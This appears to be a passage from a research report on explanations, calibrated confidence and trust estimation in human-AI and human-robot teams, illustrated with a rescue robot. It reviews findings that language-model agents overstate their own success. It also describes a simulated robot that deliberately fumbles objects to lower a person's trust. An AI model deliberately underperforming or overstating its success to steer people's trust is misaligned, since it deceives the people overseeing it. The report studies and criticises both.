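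In that experiment the advice was always right. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) varied whether the advice and the explanation were correct. They asked 136 people, 83 of them experts by the researchers' test, to identify 12 birds. Participants named each bird unaided, saw the AI's answer and explanation, and then answered again. The advice was right for six birds and wrong for six, and half the explanations in each group were correct. The explanation was a sentence about the bird's appearance for 69 people and three similar photographs for the other 67.

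The researchers calculated relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues. Correct explanations made people more likely to accept right advice, but also more likely to accept wrong advice. The effect was clearest among experts who saw photographs. When the AI was wrong, these experts kept their own right answer 57% of the time if the photographs didn't match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if all three photographs showed the species the AI had named.

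Incorrect explanations hurt non-experts more than experts. With photographs, non-experts' final accuracy was 49.3% when the explanations were correct and 36.7% when they were incorrect. With sentences, it was 48.8% and 42.9%. The AI alone scored 50% by design. Across all participants, the correctness of explanations had no significant effect on final accuracy, probably because people accepted more right advice but also more wrong advice, and the effects partly cancelled out. In *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues found that making the sentences sound more certain or more tentative, with words such as "definitely" or "might be", had no effect on reliance.

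Both experiments counted an explanation as "incorrect" if it didn't fit the AI's answer, whatever had produced that answer, which is different from being "unfaithful". For example, one sentence justified "Cerulean Warbler" with a grey head, which that species doesn't have. An attentive birdwatcher can catch that mistake. A rescuer can't catch "The floor may not hold" in the same way when the floor is weak but the real cause was the battery, because the stated reason fits the action. If anything, the rescuer is in the position of the experts who saw three matching photographs. The experiments therefore show that the content of an explanation can mislead people, but they may understate the danger of a stated reason that fits the action but isn't the real one.

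### When a simplification is good enough

Every short explanation leaves something out, so perfect accuracy is too strict a standard. A common alternative is to judge an explanation by its predictions. If the rescuer hears "I turn back in thick smoke" and can then predict what the robot will do, it hardly matters that the real calculation involved thousands of numbers. Mayne and colleagues make this their test of faithfulness. An observer sees a model's answer to one case and predicts its answer to a similar case, with and without the model's explanation. If $A$ is the share of correct predictions, the measure is

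$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases, with other language models as observers. Observers made between 0.11 and 0.37 of the possible improvement, where going from 80% to 85% counts as 0.25 because it gains 5 of the 20 points available. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Self-explanations therefore seem to contain some information that an outsider couldn't supply, which is a more hopeful result than the hint experiments would suggest.

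Explanations also help people predict a model's behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) told participants that a "robot" had answered a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up. Participants predicted better after reading the explanation for the first answer. In a parallel test with language models as judges, justifications written after the answer helped at least as much as step-by-step reasoning. An explanation may therefore be useful for prediction even if it doesn't come from the original decision process.

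A teammate may apply the stated reason to cases where it fails. Mayne and colleagues found that between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five of their observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although the same principle would have required it to go straight on.

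Mayne and colleagues' test does detect this failure, but only among the cases that the tester includes. They used only cases that differed in at most two features, because no explanation of the first case could provide the knowledge needed to predict more distant ones. That limit is sensible for a measurement, but the rescuer's next building may differ in 20 ways.

Suppose the robot that responds to heat but reports smoke says "I turn back in thick smoke", and this correctly predicts what it did in 194 of its last 200 corridors. By the predictive standard, that is an excellent explanation. But when the team enters a boiler house where many corridors are hot but free of smoke, the rescuer counts on the robot to search them, and it turns back at one after another.

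The stated reason can fail even in the original building if somebody acts on it. The rescuer opens a window to let the smoke out, but the corridor stays hot and the robot still refuses to go in. Smoke predicted the robot's behaviour only while smoke and heat occurred together. Teammates often act on the reasons they are given, so an explanation has to predict what will happen after they intervene, which is harder than predicting what the robot will do if they leave things alone.

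It therefore matters whether a simplification leaves out a real cause or replaces it with something else. If the robot does respond to smoke, and "I turn back in thick smoke" leaves out only the battery, the explanation is incomplete but safe to act on most of the time. The robot can add the exception when the battery runs low. If the robot is actually responding to heat, the same explanation leads the rescuer to try to fix the wrong problem.

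A designer can catch some of these failures during a mission. When a second model supplies the explanations, the robot can run it alongside the network and warn the rescuer that its usual reason doesn't apply whenever the two predict different actions. A language model that writes its own reasons provides no second prediction to compare, so its designer has to test the usual reasons in advance, on the kinds of building where the team will work, and give the most weight to cases where a wrong prediction could hurt somebody.

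## Saying where the agent's competence ends

Testing the robot in the kinds of building where the team will work also shows where the robot does badly. The rescuer may need to know this more than the reason for any single turn. Under NIST's knowledge limits principle, a system should identify such cases and declare them. In a comment on NIST's draft, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, called this "perhaps the most important principle".

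### At the limit and already moving

An agent can reach a limit because it was not designed for the situation, such as a flooded corridor, or because its confidence is too low, such as when dust covers the camera. The two cases call for different responses.

An agent's confidence estimate means very little in situations the agent wasn't designed for. A network trained only on dry floors might assign 95% confidence that a sheet of still water is safe to cross, because its training included no hazards hidden by water. The robot needs a separate check, such as a water sensor, and when that check finds water it should leave the decision to someone else, however high its confidence. When the situation is familiar but the evidence is poor, the confidence estimate is still useful, and the robot can often improve it by moving closer or asking a question.

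Unlike a classifier, a robot halfway down a corridor can't just withhold its answer. It has to choose among several actions:

- **Warn and carry on**, if a mistake would be cheap or easy to correct. "Camera dusty. I may miss someone lying down."
- **Ask**, if the rescuer may know something the robot doesn't and there is time to wait for an answer.
- **Hand over**, if the rescuer is ready to take control and likely to do better.
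- **Stop safely**, if nobody can take over in time. On a cracked floor this means backing up to the last firm spot, so the robot must keep a way back open before it needs one.

### Ninety per cent sure and seventy per cent right

Choosing among these depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong, so its confidence has to mean something. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right:

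$$\Pr[\text{right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c] = c$$

Suppose the robot reports on 100 occasions that it is 90% sure a service passage is open, and the passage is open only 70 times. Its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. As in the earlier example, an open passage saves the team 10 minutes and a blocked one delays it by 30, so following the robot saves time on average only if it is right more than 75% of the time. If the robot were right 90% of the time, following it would save an average of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 30 = 6$ minutes per trip. At the actual rate of 70%, the average is $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 30 = -2$ minutes. A rescuer who trusts the 90% figure follows the robot every time and loses 200 minutes over the 100 trips.

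If the designer corrected the display to 70%, the rescuer would take the known route every time, which avoids the loss but gains nothing from the robot. Now suppose half the maps were made before an aftershock, and the robot is right 45 times out of 50 with the newer maps and 25 times out of 50 with the older ones. A rescuer who knows which map the robot is using can save 300 minutes by following it only when the map is newer. The flat 70% was perfectly calibrated, but the rescuer couldn't use it to tell when the robot was more likely to be right. Lee and See make the same distinction between calibration and resolution in trust.

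Recent language-model agents have overestimated how often they succeed at programming tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks and had each model estimate the chance that its own solutions were correct. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but it succeeded 22% of the time. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the size of the gap may have changed.

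A simple statistical correction nearly eliminated GPT's calibration error, but that wouldn't help anyone choose which solutions to accept. Given one success and one failure, GPT's estimate was higher for the success only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected partway through the work weren't much better at separating successes from failures. GPT's and Claude's confidence usually fell during a run, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Asking the models to look for bugs, rather than whether the solution was correct, reduced overconfidence. With Gemini and Claude, it lowered the estimates more for failed solutions than for successful ones, which would help users tell them apart, although 100 tasks were too few to be sure of this effect.

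In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) train a small, interpretable model on confidence signals from the agent's whole sequence of actions. On eight benchmarks, the model's confidence estimates were better calibrated and better separated successes from failures.

### A number, a kind of case and a reason

A confidence number applies to one action and doesn't show the rescuer which situations to watch for. A designer can also describe a failure region, a kind of case in which the agent errs unusually often. For example, the robot might say, "I'm often wrong about passages after an aftershock." The rescuer can use this warning before the robot acts and combine it with information the robot lacks, such as a tremor its sensors missed.

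An agent helps even more when it gives the reason for a weakness. If the robot says, "My maps don't update when the building changes", the rescuer can work out that it will also be wrong about a wall that another team knocked down an hour ago, even though nobody had listed that case. The reason also suggests a remedy, such as sending the robot a photograph.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, show one way to find where a model tends to fail. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year. It classified about 80% of new cases correctly. In the training records, they replaced each person's income with a label showing whether the forest had been right about that person. They then trained a single decision tree to predict this label from the same facts, such as age,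 education and hours worked. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, and the people who meet them form a group with its own error rate.

For the robot, a path might read "map older than the aftershock, passage below ground", which describes where the robot fails. Behzad and colleagues go too far when they also present the tree as explaining why the model errs. The tree finds facts that accompany mistakes, but those facts may not be the cause, just as smoke did not cause the response of the robot that responded to heat. The tree also predicted poorly whether the forest was right, with an accuracy of 66%. This is probably partly because the forest made fewer mistakes on its training records (10%) than on new people (20%), so the tree may have had few examples of some kinds of error.

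Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, look for the kinds of cases in which people follow the AI's bad advice or ignore its good advice. Their program groups similar cases and uses a language model to describe each group. It then searches for cases outside the group that fit the description and cases inside that don't, and uses the model to improve the description. In one example, the group was first described as highways at night. After the program found busy city streets that resembled this description, it was changed to clear, uncongested highways at night.

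### Telling people about the weak spots

Behzad and colleagues tested their method on 272 people, about 50 in each of five groups. Participants judged the incomes of 10 people for practice and then 40 more for a bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was wrong about eight of the 40.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
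| The prediction, after being told that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, by one or two answers in 40, and that comparison is less secure because the researchers recruited the no-AI group separately. The last group never saw the tree or any description taken from it. Behzad and colleagues worried that this would be too much information, so they showed a figure such as "82.5%" for similar individuals. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of number and doesn't test whether a description in words would help. How people responded to the AI's mistakes did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

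The study does clearly show that people follow the number they are shown, whether it is the AI's confidence score or its accuracy for similar people. The researchers chose eight of the AI's mistakes so that the number was suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. When it was low, the odds that people followed the wrong prediction were about 40% lower with either number than with the prediction alone. When it was high, the odds were 2.8 times as high with the confidence score and 1.9 times as high with the accuracy for similar people. Over all eight mistakes, neither number made a significant difference. An agent that is overconfident about most of its mistakes could therefore mislead people more by displaying its confidence than by hiding it. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, 62% of the estimated chances of success for failed tasks were 70% or higher.

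*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the rescuer's position, because its participants supervised a process that kept changing. In two experiments, one group learned about a specific weakness of the AI, including where its errors could occur, and another group used the same AI without being told. People who knew about the weakness performed better, particularly when the AI was wrong. This suggests they relied on it more selectively, though performance is only indirect evidence of reliance. The second experiment was more demanding and added a group that worked by hand, which did worse than the people with AI support.

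Rieger and colleagues found that admitting a system's weakness had no effect on trust once people had used the system. Letting people discover a weakness for themselves may harm trust more. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an article from the German research centre TRR 318, describes an experiment by Peters and Scharlau (2025) in which participants' trust fell as the AI's advice got worse and didn't return to its original level when the advice improved.

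The timing of the information seems to matter too. Mozannar and colleagues taught people their regions beforehand, in short lessons with examples and feedback. On a task of spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs, accuracy with the AI rose from 77.2% to 82.6%. When the same people also saw a live recommendation to use or ignore the AI, they were slower and scored 79.9%. The lessons made no difference on multiple-choice questions, where the AI was far better than the people and gave convincing explanations. Live recommendations without lessons may have lowered accuracy on those questions, from 75.0% to 69.8%, but the evidence for that drop is weak.

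### When a language model is unsure

Language models can express doubt, but they rarely do so unprompted. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models tend to answer decisively rather than hedge, and that in one set of tests they reported 94% confidence on average, however good their explanations were.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a task in which a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI picks one out of 24 and places it where the person can't see. In the recorded games and replays of them, models asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions. The researchers then showed 210 people recorded moves and asked whether they would accept them. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. When the messages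 described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about the wrong moves, people accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

That is a large improvement, but the researchers placed the doubts themselves, knowing which moves were wrong. When the doubts instead followed the model's uncertainty, which was barely better than chance at identifying errors, people deferred to them but did not make better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such doubts can do more harm than good. Their participants also judged recordings, so none of them had to deal with the consequences of a bad move.

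More detail about the uncertainty doesn't necessarily help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions and a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on each uncertain word. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences.

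The uncertainty displays did change people's behaviour. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often (73% against 67%). Those who saw a score for each step checked less, following links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. Relying on the scores would be fine if they were accurate, but the researchers didn't select answers for the quality of their scores, and they note that current methods often remain overconfident about wrong answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which a medium level of uncertainty increased trust, so admitting doubt can apparently make an answer look more carefully considered than it is.

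Explaining an agent's uncertainty may add little to stating it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but explaining its uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

### Is this the most useful part of an explanation?

The Future of Life Institute's ranking concerns safe and ethical use in general, but it is also plausible for appropriate reliance. People can use a statement of limits directly to decide when to rely on the agent, whereas they have to infer this from a reason for an action. Poelitz and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations led people to accept more advice but didn't improve results more than a confidence score did. In Poelitz and colleagues' own study, well-placed doubts reduced acceptance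 of wrong moves more than precise descriptions did.

The ranking holds only if the stated limits identify the agent's actual errors. When they don't, people follow them anyway, as the four misleading cases in the income study show. A designer who can't show that the warnings separate good actions from bad ones should probably work instead on giving the rescuer something to check, such as a photograph of the passage.

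Even a well-tested agent can't warn people about failures that nobody knows about. In the puzzle study, adding similar pieces raised the models' error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed their stated uncertainty, although vague instructions did raise it. A list of known weaknesses can make this problem worse if the rescuer assumes that everything else is safe. It would be better to state where the robot has been shown to work, for example "tested in dry concrete buildings with lights on", so that a wooden building counts as unknown even if no one has seen the robot fail in one.

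Frequent warnings create a different problem, which depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose the robot makes a mistake in 5 corridors out of 100, and its warning sounds in 4 of those and in 19 of the other 95. Only 4 of the 23 warnings, about 17%, are correct. If stepping in takes two minutes and an uncorrected mistake loses twenty, the rescuer should still respond to every warning, because responding saves time on average when more than one warning in ten is correct. Here it saves 34 minutes in total. But about five in six of the interruptions are unnecessary, and after a morning of them people may stop responding.

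If the designers then improve the robot until it fails in only 1 corridor out of 100, and the warning's sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same, about 4% of warnings will be correct, and the rescuer should ignore them. When designers make a robot more reliable, they also need to make its warning more selective, or people will learn to disregard it.

A warning can also come too late to be useful. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through long tasks, language-model agents were 77% confident on average but succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end, their confidence had dropped to 65%, which was still far too high. An agent like this is most likely to ask for help near the end of a task, when little time is left for anyone to help.

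Suppose the robot has a 60% chance of crossing a shifting floor by itself. A rescuer at the controls could get it across 80% of the time with ten seconds to study the camera feed, but only 40% of the time with two. With two seconds' notice, carrying on is better than handing over, and backing up is better than both if the floor behind is still firm. The robot should therefore warn the rescuer at the corridor door that it may need to hand over, because it can already roughly estimate the risk from its known failure regions and the rescuer has time to pick up the controls. If the rescuer is too busy with a casualty to take over, the robot should wait or search somewhere else.

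## The trust estimates an agent may hold

A robot that has to cross a shifting floor may need to hand control to a rescuer, so it has to estimate how well the rescuer would operate it. It may also need to estimate whether the rescuer will let it try the crossing or stop it at the first wobble. Researchers call both trust estimates, but the first is about the rescuer's ability and the second is about the rescuer's opinion of the robot.

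### Two numbers with one name

Artificial trust is the agent's estimate of how able and willing a human teammate is to do a given task. The agent may also estimate natural trust, which is the human's trust in the agent. It can't observe this directly and has to infer it from what the person does.

*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) uses "natural trust" for the robot's estimate of how much others trust it, while other researchers use the term for the attitude itself, as this report does. Of the 101 papers that the 2026 paper reviews, 50 model artificial trust, and ten of those model both kinds of trust. The other 51 estimate only the trust that others place in the robot.

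| | Artificial trust | Estimate of the human's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the rescuer clear the stairwell, and will they? | Will the rescuer let the robot cross this floor? |
| Typical evidence | The rescuer's past results and choices of task | How often the rescuer takes over, and at what |
| Use | Dividing up tasks, offering help | Deciding when to explain and which action to try first |

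In an example from Vinanzi and colleagues, a robot helps somebody set a table. If the person often drops dishes, the robot can offer to carry them and suggest that the person fetch the cutlery. *Using Trust for Heterogeneous Human-Robot Team Task Allocation* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2021) describes how to divide a team's tasks on this basis. An estimate of how much the person trusts the robot would help it predict whether the person will stop it from picking up a glass, but wouldn't help it decide who should carry the dishes.

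A robot can make bad decisions if it confuses how much a person trusts it with how reliable that person is. An experienced rescuer who keeps overriding the robot probably doesn't trust it much, and may be right not to. If the designer has the robot count each override as a sign that the rescuer is unreliable, the robot will take work away from the most capable person on the team.

### Competence and willingness

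Artificial trust has parts that call for different responses. *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2023) starts from Falcone and Castelfranchi's model, in which one agent's trust in another consists of several beliefs. The competence belief is that the other has the abilities the task requires. The willingness belief is that the other will do the task in the circumstances, whatever their abilities. The dependence belief is about how much the agent needs the other to do the task.

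Suppose one rescuer will attempt the stairwell with probability 0.9 and succeed in 60% of attempts, while another will attempt it with probability 0.6 and succeed in 90%. The stairwell gets cleared with probability 0.54 either way. The robot should offer the first rescuer help with the work and ask the second whether they would rather do something else, since help would be wasted if they don't intend to go. It can't choose between these responses if it stores only the combined probability.

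Both beliefs are about things the agent can't see. Centeio Jorge and colleagues use *krypta* for a person's inner qualities, such as ability or honesty, and *manifesta* for the behaviour that gives clues to them. The agent observes the manifesta, infers the krypta and predicts what the person will do.

Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, looked for usable cues in an online experiment with 54 people. Participants moved around a simple two-dimensional supermarket where two artificial agents asked for products. They chose which agent to help, and could then fetch the product, lie about fetching it, or give up and move on. The researchers designed their measures around ability, benevolence and integrity, which an influential model of trust in organisations treats as the basis of trustworthiness.

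Cues for all three qualities were related to participants' trustworthiness, but it depended mainly on their playing strategy and how they weighed costs and benefits. This makes it harder for a designer to infer character from behaviour. Someone who abandons a request for a product at the far end of the shop may just be saving time, and might readily fetch the next one.

The results also depend on what counts as trustworthy, and Centeio Jorge and colleagues admit that there is no ground truth for this. They tried comparing their measures with people's views of their own trustworthiness, but those views may also be wrong. They propose instead to judge an artificial trust model by the decisions it leads to, compared with those of an agent that always trusts people, one that never does, and one that decides at random. This seems the right test for a team, although a model that misjudges the person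 could still pass if mistakes have little effect on the task.

### Seven in ten and seventy in a hundred

The simplest way to turn a record of successes and failures into an estimate is a beta distribution. It assigns a probability to every possible success rate between 0 and 1, and two numbers, $a$ and $b$, fix its shape. With $a = b = 1$ all rates are equally likely, which is a reasonable start for a robot that knows nothing about the rescuer. Each success adds 1 to $a$ and each failure adds 1 to $b$. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the average of the distribution is

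$$\frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

If the robot has watched the rescuer try to clear ten blocked doorways and succeed at seven, the estimate is $8/12$, or 0.67. If it has watched a hundred attempts and seventy successes, the estimate is $71/102$, or 0.70. The scores are nearly the same, but the certainty behind them is very different:

| Record | Estimate | Range that holds the true rate with 95% probability | Chance that the true rate is below 0.6 | Estimate after three more failures |
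|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in 10 | 0.67 | 0.39 to 0.89 | 30% | 0.53 |
| 70 in 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.78 | 2% | 0.68 |

Suppose the robot should leave a doorway to the rescuer whenever the chance of success is above 0.6. Both estimates are above 0.6, so the robot's certainty doesn't affect its decision about the next doorway. It does matter when the robot plans who does what for the rest of the day. With the short record, three failures in a row would reverse the decision, so the robot should keep watching before it settles the plan. The same failures would barely change an estimate based on the long record.

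*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) uses beta distributions to model how a person's trust in a robot changes as they watch it work. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) updates this kind of estimate at every step of a task, using a continuous score for how well the task is going.

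The basic calculation does not account for the difficulty of an attempt, how recent it was, or the rescuer's condition at the time. It treats a light door and a jammed steel one as the same kind of attempt, and it gives a success this morning as much weight as a failure ten minutes ago, when the rescuer was exhausted.

### Inferring trust from interventions

OPTIMo, which Xu and Dudek published in 2015, is an early model for estimating a person's trust while they work. It treats a supervisor's trust in a robot as a hidden quantity that changes from moment to moment. The model predicts trust from the robot's recent performance and checks that prediction against the supervisor's behaviour. In the original setting, a drone tracked its operator's trust largely by how much the operator intervened. OPTIMo only estimates trust, but *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) suggests that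 a robot could use such an estimate to decide when to start repairing trust.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) goes further by letting the estimate guide the robot's actions. The robot clears a table holding three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. When it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or take the object away. The team gains 1 point if the robot moves a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If the robot drops an object, the team loses nothing for a bottle, 4 points for the can and 9 for the glass. If the person takes the object away, the team gains nothing.

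The person's trust, $\theta$, is a hidden number from 1 to 7. The robot keeps a probability for each level and repeats the same steps for every object.

1. **Input.** The robot records which object it reached for, whether the person stepped in, and whether the robot succeeded.
2. **Learning from the person's choice.** More trust means a higher expectation, $b$, that the robot will succeed. If success is worth $r^S$ and failure $r^F$, the model sets the probability that the person lets the robot continue at

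$$\Pr[\text{continue}] = S\big(b\,r^S + (1-b)\,r^F\big), \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

   The robot then raises the probability of the trust levels at which the person's choice was likely and lowers the others.

3. **Learning from the outcome.** What the person has just seen changes their trust. The model predicts the new level as $\alpha\theta + \beta$ plus some random variation, with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each outcome.
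4. **Output.** The result is an updated set of probabilities for the seven levels. A planning program uses it to choose the next object, aiming for the highest total score over the whole task.

Letting a robot pick up something breakable is much stronger evidence of trust than letting it pick up something unbreakable. Suppose a person is equally likely to be wary, giving the robot a 60% chance of success with any object, or confident, giving it 90%. For the glass, the formula gives a 14% probability that the wary person lets the robot continue and 86% for the confident one. If the person does let it continue, the robot should now be 86% sure that they are confident. For an unbreakable bottle, the two probabilities are 65% and 71%, so the same choice would raise the robot's estimate only from 50% to 52%.

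Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues set the values in the formulas using data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell more steeply when it had been high. Including trust made the model only slightly better at predicting when people stepped in (a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4 without it), even though the model with trust had more values to fit.

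The planner started with the bottles, which even a wary person will leave to the robot, and left the glass until last. A comparison robot that ignored trust started with the glass. In an online test with 201 people, participants stepped in 31% less often at the glass and 54% less often at the can when the robot took trust into account. In a laboratory test with 20 people and a real robot arm, participants stepped in 71% less often at the glass and never at the can. Teams scored significantly higher in both tests.

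The robot never failed in these tests, so every intervention was a mistake. The tests therefore show that the method reduces underreliance, but they couldn't show whether it would also discourage people from intervening when they should.

The researchers explored that case only in simulation, with a robot that dropped the glass nine times in ten and was allowed to fail on purpose. The robot reached for the can first to test the simulated person's trust. If the person let it continue, it deliberately fumbled the bottles to make the person more likely to step in when it reached for the glass. This plan scored better on average than one that maximised trust (−1.36 against −1.65).

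So more trust isn't always better for the team, which fits the idea of appropriate reliance. But the fumbles would also mislead the person into thinking the robot can't handle bottles. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that their robot arm couldn't talk. A robot that can talk should say "I usually drop glasses", which protects the glass without deceiving anyone.

### One model for both directions

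*A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same mathematics for a person's trust in a robot and a robot's trust in a person. The model also covers the light door and the steel one, because it describes each task by what it requires.

The inputs are the task's requirements and the results of earlier tasks. Each requirement is a level between 0 and 1 on some capability, such as lifting or finding the way through smoke. The agent treats the person's level on each capability as equally likely to be anywhere between a lower limit $\ell$ and an upper limit $u$. At the start, $\ell = 0$ and $u = 1$.

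Suppose the rescuer lifts a beam rated 0.4. Their lifting level must be at least that high, so $\ell$ rises to 0.4. If they then fail to lift a beam rated 0.8, $u$ falls to 0.8. If the rescuer later lifts a beam rated 0.9, this surprise widens the range by raising $u$ to 0.9.

The output is the probability that the person will succeed at a new task. For a capability on which the task requires level $r$, the robot computes

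$$\psi(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r \le \ell \\ \dfrac{u-r}{u-\ell} & \text{if } \ell < r < u \\ 0 & \text{if } r \ge u \end{cases}$$

and multiplies the results for all the capabilities. With a lifting range of 0.4 to 0.8, a beam rated 0.5 gives $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$. If the beam lies in smoke that requires level 0.3, and the rescuer's range for smoke is 0.2 to 0.7, that part gives $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. The robot's trust in the rescuer for this beam is $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$.

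If the rescuer fails because they get lost in the smoke, the update lowers the upper limit of every capability to what the task required. The limit for lifting therefore also falls to 0.5, although the rescuer never touched the beam. The robot's trust in the rescuer to lift a beam rated 0.6 in clear air drops from 0.5 to 0. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues also offer a slower update for robots, which fits the limits to success rates. It gives a single failure less weight but requires a long history.

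To model a person's trust in a robot, the researchers replaced the sharp limits on what counts as capable enough with a gradual curve. They tested this version on 284 people, who rated how much sensing and processing four driving tasks would demand of an automated car. Participants watched videos of the car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks and rated their trust in it for the fourth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions were off by 0.196 on average, compared with 0.220 for a model that judged the tasks' similarity from their descriptions and 0.280 for one similar to OPTIMo, which was at a disadvantage because it was meant for a single task. The new model's average error is still large, at nearly a fifth of the scale.

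The artificial trust version has weaker support. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested it only in a simulation, on invented teammates whose capabilities never changed. The simulation shows that the calculation can recover fixed capabilities from enough results, but real rescuers tire, learn and sometimes choose not to try. Testing only in simulation is common in this field, and Vinanzi and colleagues found it in 55 of the 101 papers they reviewed.

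### How the numbers go wrong

A robot will rarely have enough observations to estimate a rescuer's success rate accurately. Estimating a rate of about 70% to within ten percentage points either way takes about 80 comparable attempts, and no rescuer clears 80 stairwells in a day. The robot's own decisions can also prolong the shortage. If the robot takes over the stairwells after the rescuer fails twice early on, it never sees the rescuer clear another one, and its low estimate doesn't change.

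Many cues also have innocent causes. In *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024) note that a person may be less willing to do a particular task because they prefer another one, because another one is closer, or because they are choosing tasks they have seen before. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a machine's malfunction made people less willing to collaborate with it, so the robot itself may be the cause.

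Interventions are just as ambiguous. A rescuer may take the controls because they distrust the robot, because they have heard somebody calling from another room, or because they want the practice. The table-clearing model would treat all three as signs of low trust. The robot might then waste ten minutes of the team's time on easy corridors, trying to regain trust it hadn't lost. It would often be quicker for the robot to ask the rescuer why they took over.

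People may also change their behaviour once they know an agent is scoring them. A rescuer who learns that abandoned tasks lower the score may stay too long at a door that won't open, or avoid difficult doors. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues describe a loop in which the agent's decisions, and how it communicates them, affect the person's trust and behaviour, which then become the agent's next evidence. They had designed but not yet run a search-and-rescue study of part of this loop, so how strongly people react to being scored remains uncertain.

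Keeping the score secret would avoid that reaction, but Vinanzi and colleagues argue that people should know when a robot is monitoring and evaluating them. The designer should therefore choose evidence that stays useful after people know about it. A record of cleared doorways is better evidence than quick replies, provided that the score accounts for how difficult each doorway was. A rescuer can reply faster without doing any more work, but the surest way to improve the record is to clear doorways.

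## Explaining a trust estimate to the person it concerns

Suppose the rescuer reports that a storeroom is empty, and the robot later finds someone in it. The robot lowers its estimate of how reliable the rescuer's reports are and starts rechecking every room the rescuer has searched. This slows both of them down, and the rescuer will want to know why the robot is rechecking the rooms.

When a robot explains a turn in a corridor, it has sensor readings about the floor that the rescuer can't see, but when it explains its estimate of how far to trust the rescuer, the rescuer knows more about their own conduct than it does. They may have searched a different storeroom, pressed the wrong button, or left before the other person came in. A good explanation therefore has to let the rescuer correct the robot.

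### From a score to something the rescuer can dispute

"My trust in you is now 0.3" discloses a belief without giving a reason, so it doesn't satisfy NIST's explanation principle. Adding "because your competence is low" supplies a reason, but the rescuer can't check it or argue with it. The robot could say this instead:

"You reported storeroom 4 empty at 10:15, and I found a person there at 10:30. I'll recheck the rooms you report until I've confirmed two more of your reports. I've checked only three so far, and the person may have arrived after you left."

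This explanation is meaningful to the rescuer because it names an event and a consequence. The rescuer can reply that they reported storeroom 14, not 4. They also know what the robot will do next and when it will stop.

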